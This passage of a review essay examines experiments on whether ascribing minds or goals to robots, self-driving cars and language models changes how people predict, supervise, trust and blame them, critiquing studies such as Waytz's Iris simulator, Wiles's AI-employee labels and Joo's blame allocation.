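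This is a belief about somebody else's mind, and Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots don't have the machinery to form one. Assuming that a robot has such a belief could easily lead to a wrong prediction. A robot that knows only where it last saw the ball will choose the blue cup, while one that suspects a trick might choose the red one. The researchers didn't report a test of this, but they found that viewers who credited Pepper with suspicion were less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a negotiation. These viewers had arrived at that interpretation themselves, so they may simply have been people who bargain harder.

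### What a self-driving car knows about a hidden pedestrian

What a self-driving car can perceive matters more than what Pepper can, because people step in front of cars. Two short conference papers from 2023, both in Linköping University's publication records, dealt with people's assumptions about self-driving cars. In one, Thellman, Pettersson and colleagues asked whether people think the cars see what human drivers see. The other was about whether people assume the cars have object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight.

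A human driver who sees a girl walk behind a parked van knows that she is still there. Driving software often loses track of her and then plans the car's path using only the people currently in view. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) calls the sudden appearance of hidden pedestrians a critical safety challenge for autonomous driving. Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) cites a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along in a situation where a human driver would have known the person was still there.

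Someone who is right about a machine's goal can still mispredict its behavior if they don't know what it can perceive and remember. Suppose a car wants to avoid hitting people and slows down for anyone who may be about to cross, but it can't see through vans and forgets a person three seconds after losing sight of her.

| Scene | Whom the car has on record | Prediction from the facts | Prediction from the car's record |
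|---|---|---|---|
| A girl stands at the kerb in plain view, about to cross | The girl | It slows | It slows |
| She has been behind a van for ten seconds and is about to step out | Nobody | It slows | It drives on |
| She went behind the van a second ago and has climbed into it | The girl | It drives on | It slows |

The right-hand column is correct in all three scenes. An onlooker who knows the car's goal but relies on her own knowledge of the street will be right about the first scene and wrong about the other two. The second scene is the dangerous one because she expects the car to slow down. She may then conclude that the car doesn't care about pedestrians, when it had only forgotten this one. Experience in ordinary traffic may not correct her, because most pedestrians are in plain view, where both methods give the same answer.

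In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke argue that explaining a robot's behaviour is hard because people can't reliably judge what it knows about the space they share with it. Their 2019 paper describes a busy street with three robots. The first can detect things behind walls, the second can't see through glass, and the third has senses like a person's. They suspect that people start from what they themselves can see and then adjust for each robot, which would take effort and leave many predictions too close to what a person would do. The glances at the blackout curtain fit this idea, but the even split over the shower curtain fits it less well.

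Cues that make a robot seem human may make the adjustment harder. Thellman and Ziemke cite experiments in which people's estimates of what a robot knew depended on its appearance, gender or country of origin. They knew of no study that tested whether changing such cues made people's predictions more accurate.

*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) reports interviews in which drivers of partly automated cars described what they thought the car could perceive. One thought that the car stopped and would not move when there were too many people and vehicles for it to take in. Another avoided using the autopilot in places crowded with tourists. A third believed that, when pulling out of a driveway, the car could detect pedestrians the driver couldn't see. The drivers used these theories, which concern the car's senses rather than its goals, to decide when to trust it. We can't tell from the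 interviews whether the theories were right.

Thellman, Marsja and colleagues (2023) compared people's expectations with the behaviour of a real automated shuttle bus in *Will It Yield*. Participants watched videos and took the place of pedestrians and cyclists crossing the bus's path. They judged whether the bus would stop safely in front of them, then reported whether its behaviour matched their expectations. They expected safe braking in about two thirds of the encounters, and more often for pedestrians than for cyclists. They tended to underestimate the bus's ability to give way in a way they considered safe.

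It is better for pedestrians to underestimate how readily the bus will stop than to overestimate it, because they will then wait when they could have crossed. But the result doesn't show why people's expectations were low. They may have thought that the bus hadn't seen them, that it cared more about its timetable, or that its brakes were poor. Each belief leads to the same prediction but needs a different correction.

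### Explanations and predictions

If people misjudge a machine, its makers could explain its past decisions and test whether people then predict later ones better. Celar and Byrne did this in their experiments with the drink-driving program, comparing counterfactual explanations with causal ones.

This is a proper test of prediction, but neither kind of explanation mentions a goal. The program is also poorly suited to testing whether mentioning one helps because, as with a thermostat, someone who knows the rule gains nothing from hearing about a goal.

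A self-driving car would be a better subject because it must choose among many possible actions. The next step is to give new participants the explanations that Gyevnar and colleagues collected, show them a different clip of the same car and ask what it will do. People might well predict worse after an explanation they like. For example, "It stopped to keep the pedestrians safe" is satisfying, but it would lead them to expect the car to slow down for the girl behind the van.

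### Guessing what a language model can do

People who use a language model make a related kind of prediction when they see it answer some questions and have to guess which others it will get right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people do this the human generalization function. They collected 19,000 of these guesses across 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench.

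People's guesses followed consistent patterns, so a program could predict from the text of the questions how they would generalise. The models' abilities did not always follow the same patterns. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a weak model can answer 60 questions out of 100. Its users have seen it fail often, so they give it only 20 easy ones, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model can answer 85 of the 100. People are impressed by its answers, so they give it 70 questions, and it gets 60 right and 10 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses ten, the weak model scores 9 and the stronger one scores −40. If a mistake loses only one point, the weak model scores 18 and the stronger one scores 50.

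GPT-4 is now several generations old, and stronger models will have got many of those questions right. That doesn't guarantee that people are better at choosing which tasks to give a model, because they also give stronger models harder work. Researchers have to measure the mismatch again for each new model, and the 2024 figures are mainly of historical interest.

Vafa and colleagues did not vary whether people thought of the model as having a mind or a goal. Their result resembles the curtain experiments in one respect. A person who can solve a difficult equation can normally do simple sums too, and someone who expects the same of a machine is relying on knowledge of people. This may be what misled the users of GPT-4, but that is a guess. A user who knows that a model is trying to be helpful can still predict very little about which questions it will get wrong.

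### What a decisive experiment would look like

To test whether ascribing goals improves prediction, an experimenter would have to vary the goal description and keep everything else the same. All participants would watch the same simulated car, controlled by real driving software, and the experimenter would check their predictions against what the car does. The car would have no name, voice or face. One randomly chosen group would read that the car wants to reach its destination without hitting anyone. A second would read a rule of about the same length, for example that the car slows down when its tracking program lists a person near its path. A third would read neither.

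The comparison is unfair if one description gives more information about what the car can detect. The rule above mentions a tracking record, but the description of the goal doesn't. So half of each group should also learn what the car can detect and how long it keeps a record of a person who has gone out of view. If that information helps everyone equally and the goal adds nothing, then people lacked facts about the car, and the intentional stance made little difference to their predictions.

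The choice of scenes matters just as much, because ordinary traffic would hardly distinguish between the groups. The scenes with the van show who reasons from the car's record and who reasons from the facts, but people who know the car's goal and people who know its rule will make the same prediction there once they know what is on the record. The experimenter could separate these two groups by adding a scene with an empty lane beside the car. Someone who relies on the rule expects the car to slow down, while someone who thinks about its goal may realise that it can move over and keep going. If Dennett is right, the people who know the goal should do best in scenes like this and lose their advantage when the car malfunctions.

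Some scenes could also include an object altered to give the car a false belief. *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023) examined whether drivers notice objects altered to fool a car, and what they expect the car to do next. An altered stop sign that the car misreads works like the ball in the false-belief task, because the person can see what the sign is but has to predict what the car will do from what the car takes the sign to be.

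Participants would predict what the car will do and say how sure they are. They would then give their reasons, because people who read about a goal may still think in rules, and vice versa. The experimenter could also ask whether they believe the car really has a mind, which would provide the evidence Datteri (2025) called for on whether such beliefs affect predictions.

Such an experiment would need many more people than the curtain studies had. If one group predicts correctly 60% of the time and the other 70%, the usual formula gives a sample of about 350 people per group, each making one prediction, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thellman and Ziemke had 13 usable glances at the blackout curtain and ten at the transparent one.

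## Experiments on trust and supervision

People can supervise a machine without being able to predict exactly what it will do. They can watch it, check its output and step in when it goes wrong. A common worry is that people do less of this when a machine seems to have a mind, because they trust it as they would a competent colleague. To test this, experiments have to measure supervision itself, such as whether people look at the road, open the traffic map or find the errors in a document. Many measure only trust, which isn't enough because a driver can trust her car and still watch what it does.

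### A car called Iris

For *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice. The voice explained the car's features, suggested when to use them and said what was about to happen. The second group heard nearly the same script from the experimenter, so the second and third groups differed mainly in who seemed to be speaking.

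After driving for six minutes, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was coming and plan a route. The researchers used the average rating to measure how much participants attributed a human-like mind to the car. But a participant could rate the car highly on all four questions just because they thought it had good sensors and software, and none of the questions was about whether the car wanted anything.

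On a second drive, another car pulled out and hit the car of every participant except one, who was in an ordinary car. The researchers measured how much each person's heart rate rose and had students rate from video how startled the person looked. They combined the two into a score for "behavioural trust", reasoning that people who trust a car stay calmer. In the table, a score of zero for trust or blame is roughly the average across all participants.

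| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like mind (0 to 10) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Behavioural trust was 0.68 standard deviations higher with Iris, the self-driving car with human-like features, than with the plain self-driving car. Self-reported trust did not differ reliably between the two (p = .14), although people reported more trust in both than in the ordinary car. The paper's claim that human-like features increase trust is based on a score that combines all the measures, on which Iris scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the plain self-driving car.

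Staying calm in a crash is an odd measure of trust, because a friendly voice may simply be soothing and a relaxed person may still be paying attention. The researchers also filmed how long people looked away from the simulated road, which is a much more direct measure of supervision. People rarely looked away in either self-driving car, and the name and voice made no visible difference. Autonomy did make a difference, since people in the ordinary car hardly looked away at all. The drives were short, and commuters might watch the road less after a month with Iris, but this experiment provides no evidence of that.

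Waytz and colleagues also asked about blame. Participants rated how responsible the car, its designers and the company were for the crash. They then imagined a similar crash on a real road and rated how strongly they felt that the car should be destroyed and its engineer and the company punished. People blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, but they blamed Iris 0.44 standard deviations less than the plain self-driving car. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people don't hold a competent driver responsible for a crash that someone else clearly caused. The result might well be different for a crash that the car could have avoided.

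The blame score averages all six ratings, so it can't show whether blame moved between the car and the people who made it. The average could have fallen because people blamed everyone a little less, or because they blamed the company much less and the car slightly more. To tell which happened, researchers have to report blame for each party separately, as they do in some of the experiments in the next section.

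### A satnav voice against a road sign

The recordings from real cars suggested that a satnav's voice may encourage drivers to follow its wrong turns. Large and Burnett (2014), in *The effect of different navigation voices on trust and attention*, tested a similar idea with 29 experienced drivers in a simulator. Each driver heard one of two male voices then on sale, one of which people in an earlier survey had found more trustworthy. Near the end of the drive, the road signs showed a left turn for the destination, but the satnav's instruction was to turn right.

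Twenty-two drivers followed the satnav, and most of them had the high-trust voice. This is weak evidence that the voice had an effect, because "most" of 22 could be as few as 12. Seven drivers followed the signs, so if the two groups were about equal in size, at least half of the drivers with the low-trust voice must have followed the satnav too.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Trustworthy Is The Voice of Your GPS?*, drivers with the high-trust voice were more confident when they followed the satnav, and those with the low-trust voice were more confident when they ignored it. Eight of the drivers who followed the satnav said they had never seen the sign, although the researchers had placed it directly in front of them. These drivers failed to supervise the satnav, but this doesn't show that the voice caused the failure.

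Both voices were human, so the experiment varied how trustworthy the satnav sounded but not how human it seemed. Neither the experiment nor the recordings included a silent satnav for comparison.

### Looking at the map before taking advice

Gruber (2018), in *The Effects of Mid-range Visual Anthropomorphism on Human Trust and Performance*, directly measured whether students checked a phone app's advice. The app recommended a route through an unfamiliar city to a place they had to reach on time. Students could accept or reject the route at once, or first open a traffic map that was always right. Each student did this 40 times. The app gave good advice 72% of the time for some students and 90% of the time for others.

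In the first study, 90 students saw the advice next to a picture of a traffic cone, a cone with a face and limbs, or a cartoon traffic officer. In the second, 45 students used the less reliable app with a cone, a cartoon traffic reporter or a photograph of a reporter. The table gives the percentage of bad suggestions for which students still chose the right route.

| Picture | 90% reliable | 72% reliable | 72% reliable, second study |
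|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 48% | 65% | 51% |
| Cone with a face and limbs | 57% | 76% | not used |
| Cartoon person | 60% | 72% | 64% |
| Photograph of a person | not used | not used | 62% |

(One table in the dissertation has 72% for the photograph, but its overall averages fit the 62% in the text.)

In both studies, the picture had no statistically significant effect on these figures, on stated trust, or on a score that ran from rejecting the advice without opening the map to accepting it without opening the map. Students who saw the plain cone did worst in every column, the opposite of what people worried about human-like machines would expect. This pattern may be chance, and the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction, because each group had only 15 students and the more reliable app gave each of them only four bad suggestions.

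Reliability had a clearer effect. Students chose the right route after 71% of the bad suggestions from the less reliable app, but after only 55% of those from the more reliable one. People evidently become less careful with a machine that is usually right, though they may still be better off with it. If the results are weighted by how often each app gave good and bad advice, students would have arrived on time in about 88% of the tasks with the more reliable app and 86% with the other.

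Perhaps the pictures didn't change checking because they didn't make the app seem more like a person. In a survey after the tasks, Gruber asked whether the app had mental qualities such as good intentions, and the answers didn't depend on the picture either. So although the study is good evidence that adding a face to an app does little, it can't show much about what happens when people believe a machine has a mind.

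An earlier experiment by Pak and colleagues found that younger adults trusted an app's medical advice more when it came with a photograph of a doctor than with a picture of gears. Gruber points out that gears can look like an error symbol and have nothing to do with medicine, whereas a doctor suggests expertise. Participants may have been responding to this suggestion of expertise rather than to the presence of a human face.

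### Seeming friendly and seeming clever

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the same chatbot. The version designed to seem most human had a name, a human icon and a warm, chatty style, and it varied how fast it replied. The version designed to seem least human had a robot icon and stuck to facts. People rated the first version about 0.4 points more human-like than the second on a five-point scale, but they did not rate it as more intelligent, competent or conscious.

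The participants then played a trust game for real money, in which a player hands over a sum in the hope of getting more back. Averaged across the six countries, people entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, but the same design could raise trust in one country and lower it in another. Handing over money also differs from failing to check an answer, though both involve relying on the machine.

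People may rely on a machine because it seems clever, and a friendly manner doesn't make it seem clever. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found a pattern that fits this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer said to come from ChatGPT and let them change their answers. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. Those who credited it with more intelligence, which included planning and deciding, took its advice more often. Those who credited it with more experience, such as fear and happiness, took it slightly less often.

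The advice actually came from people who had done the task before, and it was right 62% of the time. The participants' own first answers were right 63% of the time, and so were their final ones. So, on average, those who deferred to ChatGPT because it seemed intelligent were following advice no more accurate than their own first answers. They also didn't become more sceptical in the second half of the task, but they had little chance to, because they never learned whether an answer was right.

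The researchers measured people's beliefs about ChatGPT but did not vary them, so the beliefs may not have caused the behaviour. Someone who had found ChatGPT useful might both call it intelligent and follow its advice. The study does show that it's risky to rely on what people say about trust. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice.

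Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, found a similar gap between what viewers said and what they did in the experiment where someone distracts Pepper and moves a ball between two cups. 19% of viewers predicted that Pepper would find the ball, and the researchers took this as implicitly crediting it with knowing about the trick. These viewers played differently in a later game against a virtual version of the robot, but did not rate its ability to reason about other minds any higher. Viewers who then saw Pepper find the ball did rate that ability higher, but played no differently.

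Some of the 19% may have been guessing, since there were only two cups, or may have thought that Pepper had seen the ball move. The game also didn't involve supervision.

### Reviewing the work of Alex-3

Some companies now give AI agents a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and found that 23% worked at such a company. They then gave managers 20 minutes to review and sign off five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. Managers in each field got the same documents, but the stated author varied. According to the business magazine SUCCESS, some managers read that the author was an unnamed AI tool, others an AI team member called Alex-3, and others a human colleague called Alex. The researchers kept 813 responses as reliable.

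Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. It did have effects among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts. When the author was labeled an "AI employee" rather than an AI tool, these managers caught 16% fewer errors (a drop of 7 percentage points) and were 44% more likely to ask for someone else to review the documents (a rise of 22 points). They also assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

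This is the best evidence so far that describing a machine as a colleague can weaken supervision, but it comes from a small subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such companies, there were only about 60 in each of the three conditions. These companies also tended to be larger, more of them were in technology and finance, and their managers were keener on AI. Any of these differences might explain why the label mattered there and not elsewhere. The researchers suggest that "AI employee" means nothing until a company treats it as a real position, which is plausible but untested.

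*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary published by the consulting firm BCG, gives a figure of 18% fewer errors from "more than 1,200 managers". It doesn't mention that the draft paper found no significant effect across all of them, although its accountability figures match those for the draft's subgroup.

If managers in the subgroup had simply trusted the AI employee more, they would have had no reason to ask for a second review. Wiles told HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that their attitude was closer to "it's already not my job". A second reviewer might catch errors the first missed, but only if he doesn't also assume someone else is checking. Second reviews also cost money. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that 98% of a control group asked for one when it was free, and 45% when it was costly.

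According to the same account, managers reviewed the documents most carefully when they thought a human had written them. This counts against the idea that people check less when the author seems to have a mind, since a human colleague clearly has one. Managers may check a colleague's work because they expect people to make mistakes, or because they would have to answer for those mistakes. One manager in the study said that when the company's AI agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. The researchers object that the humans who deployed Kevin are responsible.

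The experiment varied a job title and a name, and no one was told what the AI was trying to achieve. The phrase "AI tool for checking invoices" suggests the same purpose as the job title.

### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to varying whether machines are described as having goals. Three groups each watched a different short video about language models, based on one of Dennett's stances. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with agency and intentions. All three videos had the same narrator, style and introduction. A fourth group watched no video.

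In a first study with 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities than the other groups did. They trusted the models' output no more than the other groups did, and less than people who saw the tool video did (4.3 against 4.8 out of seven).

In a second study, 604 viewers answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have completely banned diving there. Although talk of intentions changed what people believed about the model, viewers gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen (p = .487).

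The machine video did reduce agreement when Theta contradicted itself. People who had seen it agreed with 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. The effect is small, and more caution didn't necessarily mean better judgement. Half of the contradictory answers were right, so rejecting them all would have been no more accurate than accepting them all.

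The companion video also presented the model as a social partner, in addition to ascribing goals to it. A viewer could easily accept that a model is trying to give a helpful answer and still find the idea of its company absurd. Testing the effect of ascribing goals alone would require a video that describes what the model is trying to do without presenting it as a friend.

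## Experiments on blame when a machine seems to have a mind

The driving-simulator experiment combined blame for the car with blame for its makers, but other researchers have asked about each separately, mostly in vignette experiments. They write a short story about a machine that does harm, vary some detail of it at random, and ask people who read it who is at fault.

The worry that talk of a machine's wants will shift blame comes from how people blame each other. How much they blame a man for breaking a window depends heavily on whether he wanted to break it.

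### How people blame each other

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe blame as the result of a series of questions that people usually ask in the same order. Someone notices an event that broke a norm and asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, she may be angry or sad, but she has no one to blame. If somebody did, she asks whether they did it intentionally, and the answer determines what she asks next.

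If an observer thinks an act was intentional, she looks for the person's reasons. She blames a man little or not at all if he hit a stranger to defend himself, because that is a good reason, but she blames him a great deal if he did it out of revenge.

When people think a harm was unintentional, they ask whether the person they might blame had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Being able to prevent a harm includes being able to foresee it. For example, if a toddler falls into a garden pond while his babysitter is on the phone, people will blame the babysitter, because it was her job to watch him and she could have done so. They will blame her much less if he falls through a rotten drain cover hidden under the grass.

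Malle and colleagues add that people blame only those who can understand norms, remember them and change their behaviour to fit. That is why nobody blames a baby for breaking a vase. Blame, unlike anger, needs grounds. People can be angry at the weather, but it would be odd to say that someone deserves blame but you can't say why. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the theory, links the need for grounds to the harm that blaming can do to the critic, the accused and the community.

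When Malle and colleagues published the theory, earlier research had supported several of its steps, but the only tests of the whole sequence came from their own laboratory. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replied that the process may run in both directions and repeat itself. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, similarly suggests that people may reason backwards from an outcome to a state of mind. Someone who reads that a car hit a cyclist might decide that the car was reckless *because* it hit him. This is a problem for any study in which people learn about the harm before they judge how much of a mind the machine has.

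### What the theory implies for a machine with a goal

The theory is about people, so its implications for machines have to be worked out. Imagine that a video site shows a three-year-old a violent cartoon, and her mother says the program wanted to keep her watching. According to Malle and colleagues, adults count an act as intentional if it involves a desire, a belief, an intention, skill and awareness. The mother has mentioned only the desire, so she may not believe the program frightened the child on purpose. She may think it was trying to hold the child's attention and had no idea the cartoon would frighten the child. In that case she will ask whether the program could have foreseen the harm, and if she thinks it has no notion of fear, she won't blame it much.

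People who think a program knew it would frighten a child will look for its reason, and they can find one in the goal they ascribe to it. Keeping the child watching is a poor excuse for frightening her. But if a car scrapes a parked van because it "wanted" to avoid a child, the goal is a good excuse. Ascribing a goal to a machine could therefore make people blame it more or less, depending on the goal. An experiment that varies only how humanlike a machine seems can't detect this.

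The child's mother has to judge the company separately. It presumably didn't intend the child to see the cartoon, so she will ask whether it could and should have prevented this. Talk of what the program wanted might lower her blame for the company if it suggests that the program had escaped the company's control, or raise it if she concludes that the company built something that will do anything to hold a child's attention. The theory doesn't require the total amount of blame to be fixed, so she can blame the program more without blaming the company less.

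Many people may not think a machine can act intentionally. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, asked people to explain their judgements of wrongs committed by AIs and by humans. Participants more often denied that the AI had agency, treating it as programmed and therefore as not having meant the result. When a human had done the same thing, they tended to hold the person fully responsible or to excuse it as a mistake.

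### An AI with a dog and a favourite film

When Stanford's medical centre first allocated COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, the list included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Managers apologised and pointed to a "very complex" algorithm, and some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo (2024) opens *It's the AI's fault, not mine* with this case and asks whether people more readily blame an AI when they see a mind in it, and whether they then blame others less. Joo suggests that AIs may be convenient targets because wrongly accusing a person carries risks that wrongly accusing a program does not.

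In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as an AI giving high-status people priority for vaccines or one hiding important news from the public. They rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought the AI was aware, could plan, made intentional decisions, felt emotions and had a personality. They also divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind, people on average assigned the AI 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about three points less. The programmer's and government's shares didn't change reliably.

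This study measured how much of a mind people saw in the AI but did not vary it. People may therefore have blamed the AI first and seen more of a mind in it afterwards, which would fit the backwards reasoning Kupfer describes.

The second study, with 163 people, did vary it. In one version of the vaccine story, a university had developed an artificial intelligence to decide the order of vaccination. In the other, the AI was called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked reading, hiking and coffee, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. People rated the mind of the plain AI at 2.3 out of seven and Tay's at only 3.0. This time they rated separately, from one to seven, how much each party was at fault. They blamed Tay about 0.7 points more than the plain AI (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.2). They didn't blame the programmers, the company or the government any less; those ratings rose slightly,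 but not by a statistically significant amount.

Participants in the first two studies may have blamed the AI partly because they read little about anyone else. Joo therefore described the other parties in the third study, in which a company's AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The 101 participants read that the company had planned and paid for the AI, that a programmer named Hana had developed it and that a management team shared the final decisions about which videos were safe. Half of them also read that the AI was named Tony, was fun-loving, played guitar, had situational awareness and could "make intentional decisions". The participants again divided up 100% of the responsibility. Those who read about Tony assigned more of it to the AI, and less to the company, than those who read about the unnamed AI.

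The evidence for both changes is weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which check for a change in only one direction and halve the p-value when the change goes that way. These gave p = .04 for the AI and p = .045 for the company. Two-tailed tests would have given about .09 for each, above the usual limit of .05. A one-tailed test is defensible for the AI because Joo had predicted that people would blame it more. It is harder to defend for the company because Joo had predicted that someone would be blamed less but had not specified who.

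Joo's descriptions mainly made the AI more human-like. They gave it a name, a gender and hobbies, and in Tony's case also the ability to decide. None of them included a goal behind the way the AI ordered the vaccines or chose the videos. Tay's liking for coffee is a preference of sorts, but it doesn't affect who gets vaccinated. In all three studies, people blamed the company more than they blamed the AI, however human the AI seemed.

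### Why shares and ratings disagree

Blame for the company fell in the two studies that made people divide up 100% of the blame (a forced-share measure) but not in the one that let them rate each party on its own scale (a separate-rating measure). Part of this difference is arithmetic. If people rate an AI and a company from one to seven and those ratings are converted into shares, a higher rating for the AI lowers the company's share even when the company's own rating stays the same.

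| | Rating of the AI | Rating of the company | AI's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI seems like an ordinary program | 2 | 6 | 25% | 75% |
| The AI seems to have a mind | 4 | 6 | 40% | 60% |

The company's share of the blame drops from 75% to 60%, although nobody blames it any less. Even if people raised the company's blame rating to 7, the top of the scale, its share would fall to 64%. Keeping its share at 75% would require a rating of 12.

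The same arithmetic applies to Joo's first study. The AI's extra 3.8 points had to come from the other parties' shares, so the drop in the company's share doesn't show that anyone judged the company less harshly. This holds even if people don't set shares in exact proportion to their ratings.

Rating each party's blame separately also has drawbacks. Someone who has already given a company six out of seven has little room to go higher, and people can blame everyone heavily without saying who deserves it most. Asking people to divide a fixed total of blame is appropriate when the thing being divided really is fixed, such as damages that two defendants must pay between them. But to show that blame has moved from a company to its machine, researchers need to find that people judge the company itself less harshly.

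Joo suggests that people found it harder to tell the parties' roles apart when they could rate each party freely, and advises caution because the results depend on the measure. The three studies also used different stories and gave different amounts of detail about the people involved, so the measure may not be the only reason their results differ. Asking the same participants for both ratings and shares would show whether the measure alone explains the difference.

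### Calling a machine an autonomous robot

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, changed much less between conditions than Joo did. In one of their stories, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt in a car factory when a metal rod goes through his shoulder. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, while others read that "a fabrication machine" was moving it. The rest of the story was identical and gave the machine no name, face or hobbies.

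The first study used 24 such accidents, in settings from surgery to cleaning, and each of its 145 participants read eight of them. People blamed the "robot" 0.29 points more than the "machine" on a seven-point scale. The label changed their blame of a manager whose job was to keep employees safe by only 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 points less blame to 0.15 points more. Any reduction in the manager's blame was therefore small, even compared with the modest increase for the robot.

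A second study of 143 people found almost the same increase for the robot, 0.35 points. Participants rated robots and machines equally low on the ability to feel, close to the bottom of the scale, so they evidently didn't blame the robot more because they thought it had feelings. They did think it had more agency, such as self-control and the ability to influence what happens, and those who saw more agency in a machine blamed it more.

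In both studies, the blame score included agreement that the machine "caused this accident to happen". Causing an accident is different from deserving blame for it, and a reader might well think that an autonomous robot is more likely than an ordinary machine to have caused one. Dawtry and Callan left this item out of their third study, in which 282 people read about an armed robot on a military raid. The robot fires its machine gun in circumstances that aren't fully clear, and a girl later dies of her wounds. One version of the robot had better sensors and navigation than the other, recognised people and objects better, and worked with less human oversight.

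| Who was rated | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| The commanding officer | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The technical operator | 4.9 | 4.7 |

People blamed the more sophisticated robot more. Blame for the operator fell slightly, but the drop could easily have been due to chance. People rated the robot's agency before reading about the raid, so they couldn't have based those ratings on the girl's death.

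These studies come closest to varying autonomy alone, but they also changed other things. The label added "autonomous" but also replaced "machine" with "robot", which may bring to mind something with arms and a head. In the military story, the robot's abilities changed along with its independence. Neither the label nor the story added information about what the robot was trying to do.

The range of settings in Dawtry and Callan's experiments is a strength. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), much of the research on mind perception has tested a single AI, a handful of them or "AI" in the abstract, although AIs differ in looks, purpose and how much emotion they express. But Dawtry and Callan asked only about people who supervised or used the machines, so their results don't show whether a robot's designers are blamed less if it seems autonomous.

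### The robot that managed the potatoes

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), report a result that looks more like a shift. Their 347 participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser despite calculating a 20% chance that it will pollute the groundwater. The researchers described Jarvis at three levels of sophistication. The simplest version had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but no concept of pollution or human health. The second had all of these concepts and could form hypotheses about what people think. The third also had something like emotions. For instance, it had learned to associate distress with a low battery.

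People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were far less willing to say that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. Adding the emotions made no further difference. According to the paper's abstract, more blame shifts from the human user to a more sophisticated system. But the effect of the robot's sophistication on blame for the company was not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

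Even if the effect is real, the robot may not have taken over any of the company's blame. Participants rated the robot for using the fertiliser and the company for having Jarvis manage the fields, which are two different acts. Leaving the fields to a robot that doesn't understand pollution is plainly more careless than leaving them to one that does. Participants also thought that choosing the simplest robot was more wrong and more reckless, and both differences were clearly significant. On Malle and colleagues' theory, the company with the better robot had done more to prevent the harm, so it would deserve less blame even if nobody thought of blaming the robot.

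Insurers and courts would presumably want to know which explanation is right. If people excuse a company because it bought a safer machine, they are rewarding it for taking care. If they excuse it because the machine seems like somebody else who can take the blame, a company could reduce its own blame by making the same machine sound more like a person. A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the robot's abilities the same and changing only how the company describes them.

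### What the robot knew

In an earlier experiment also set in the potato fields, the same researchers (Stuart and Kneer 2021, *Guilty Artificial Minds*) told 513 people that Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. They also varied whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater, and whether heavy rain diluted it harmlessly or a dry season left many people ill.

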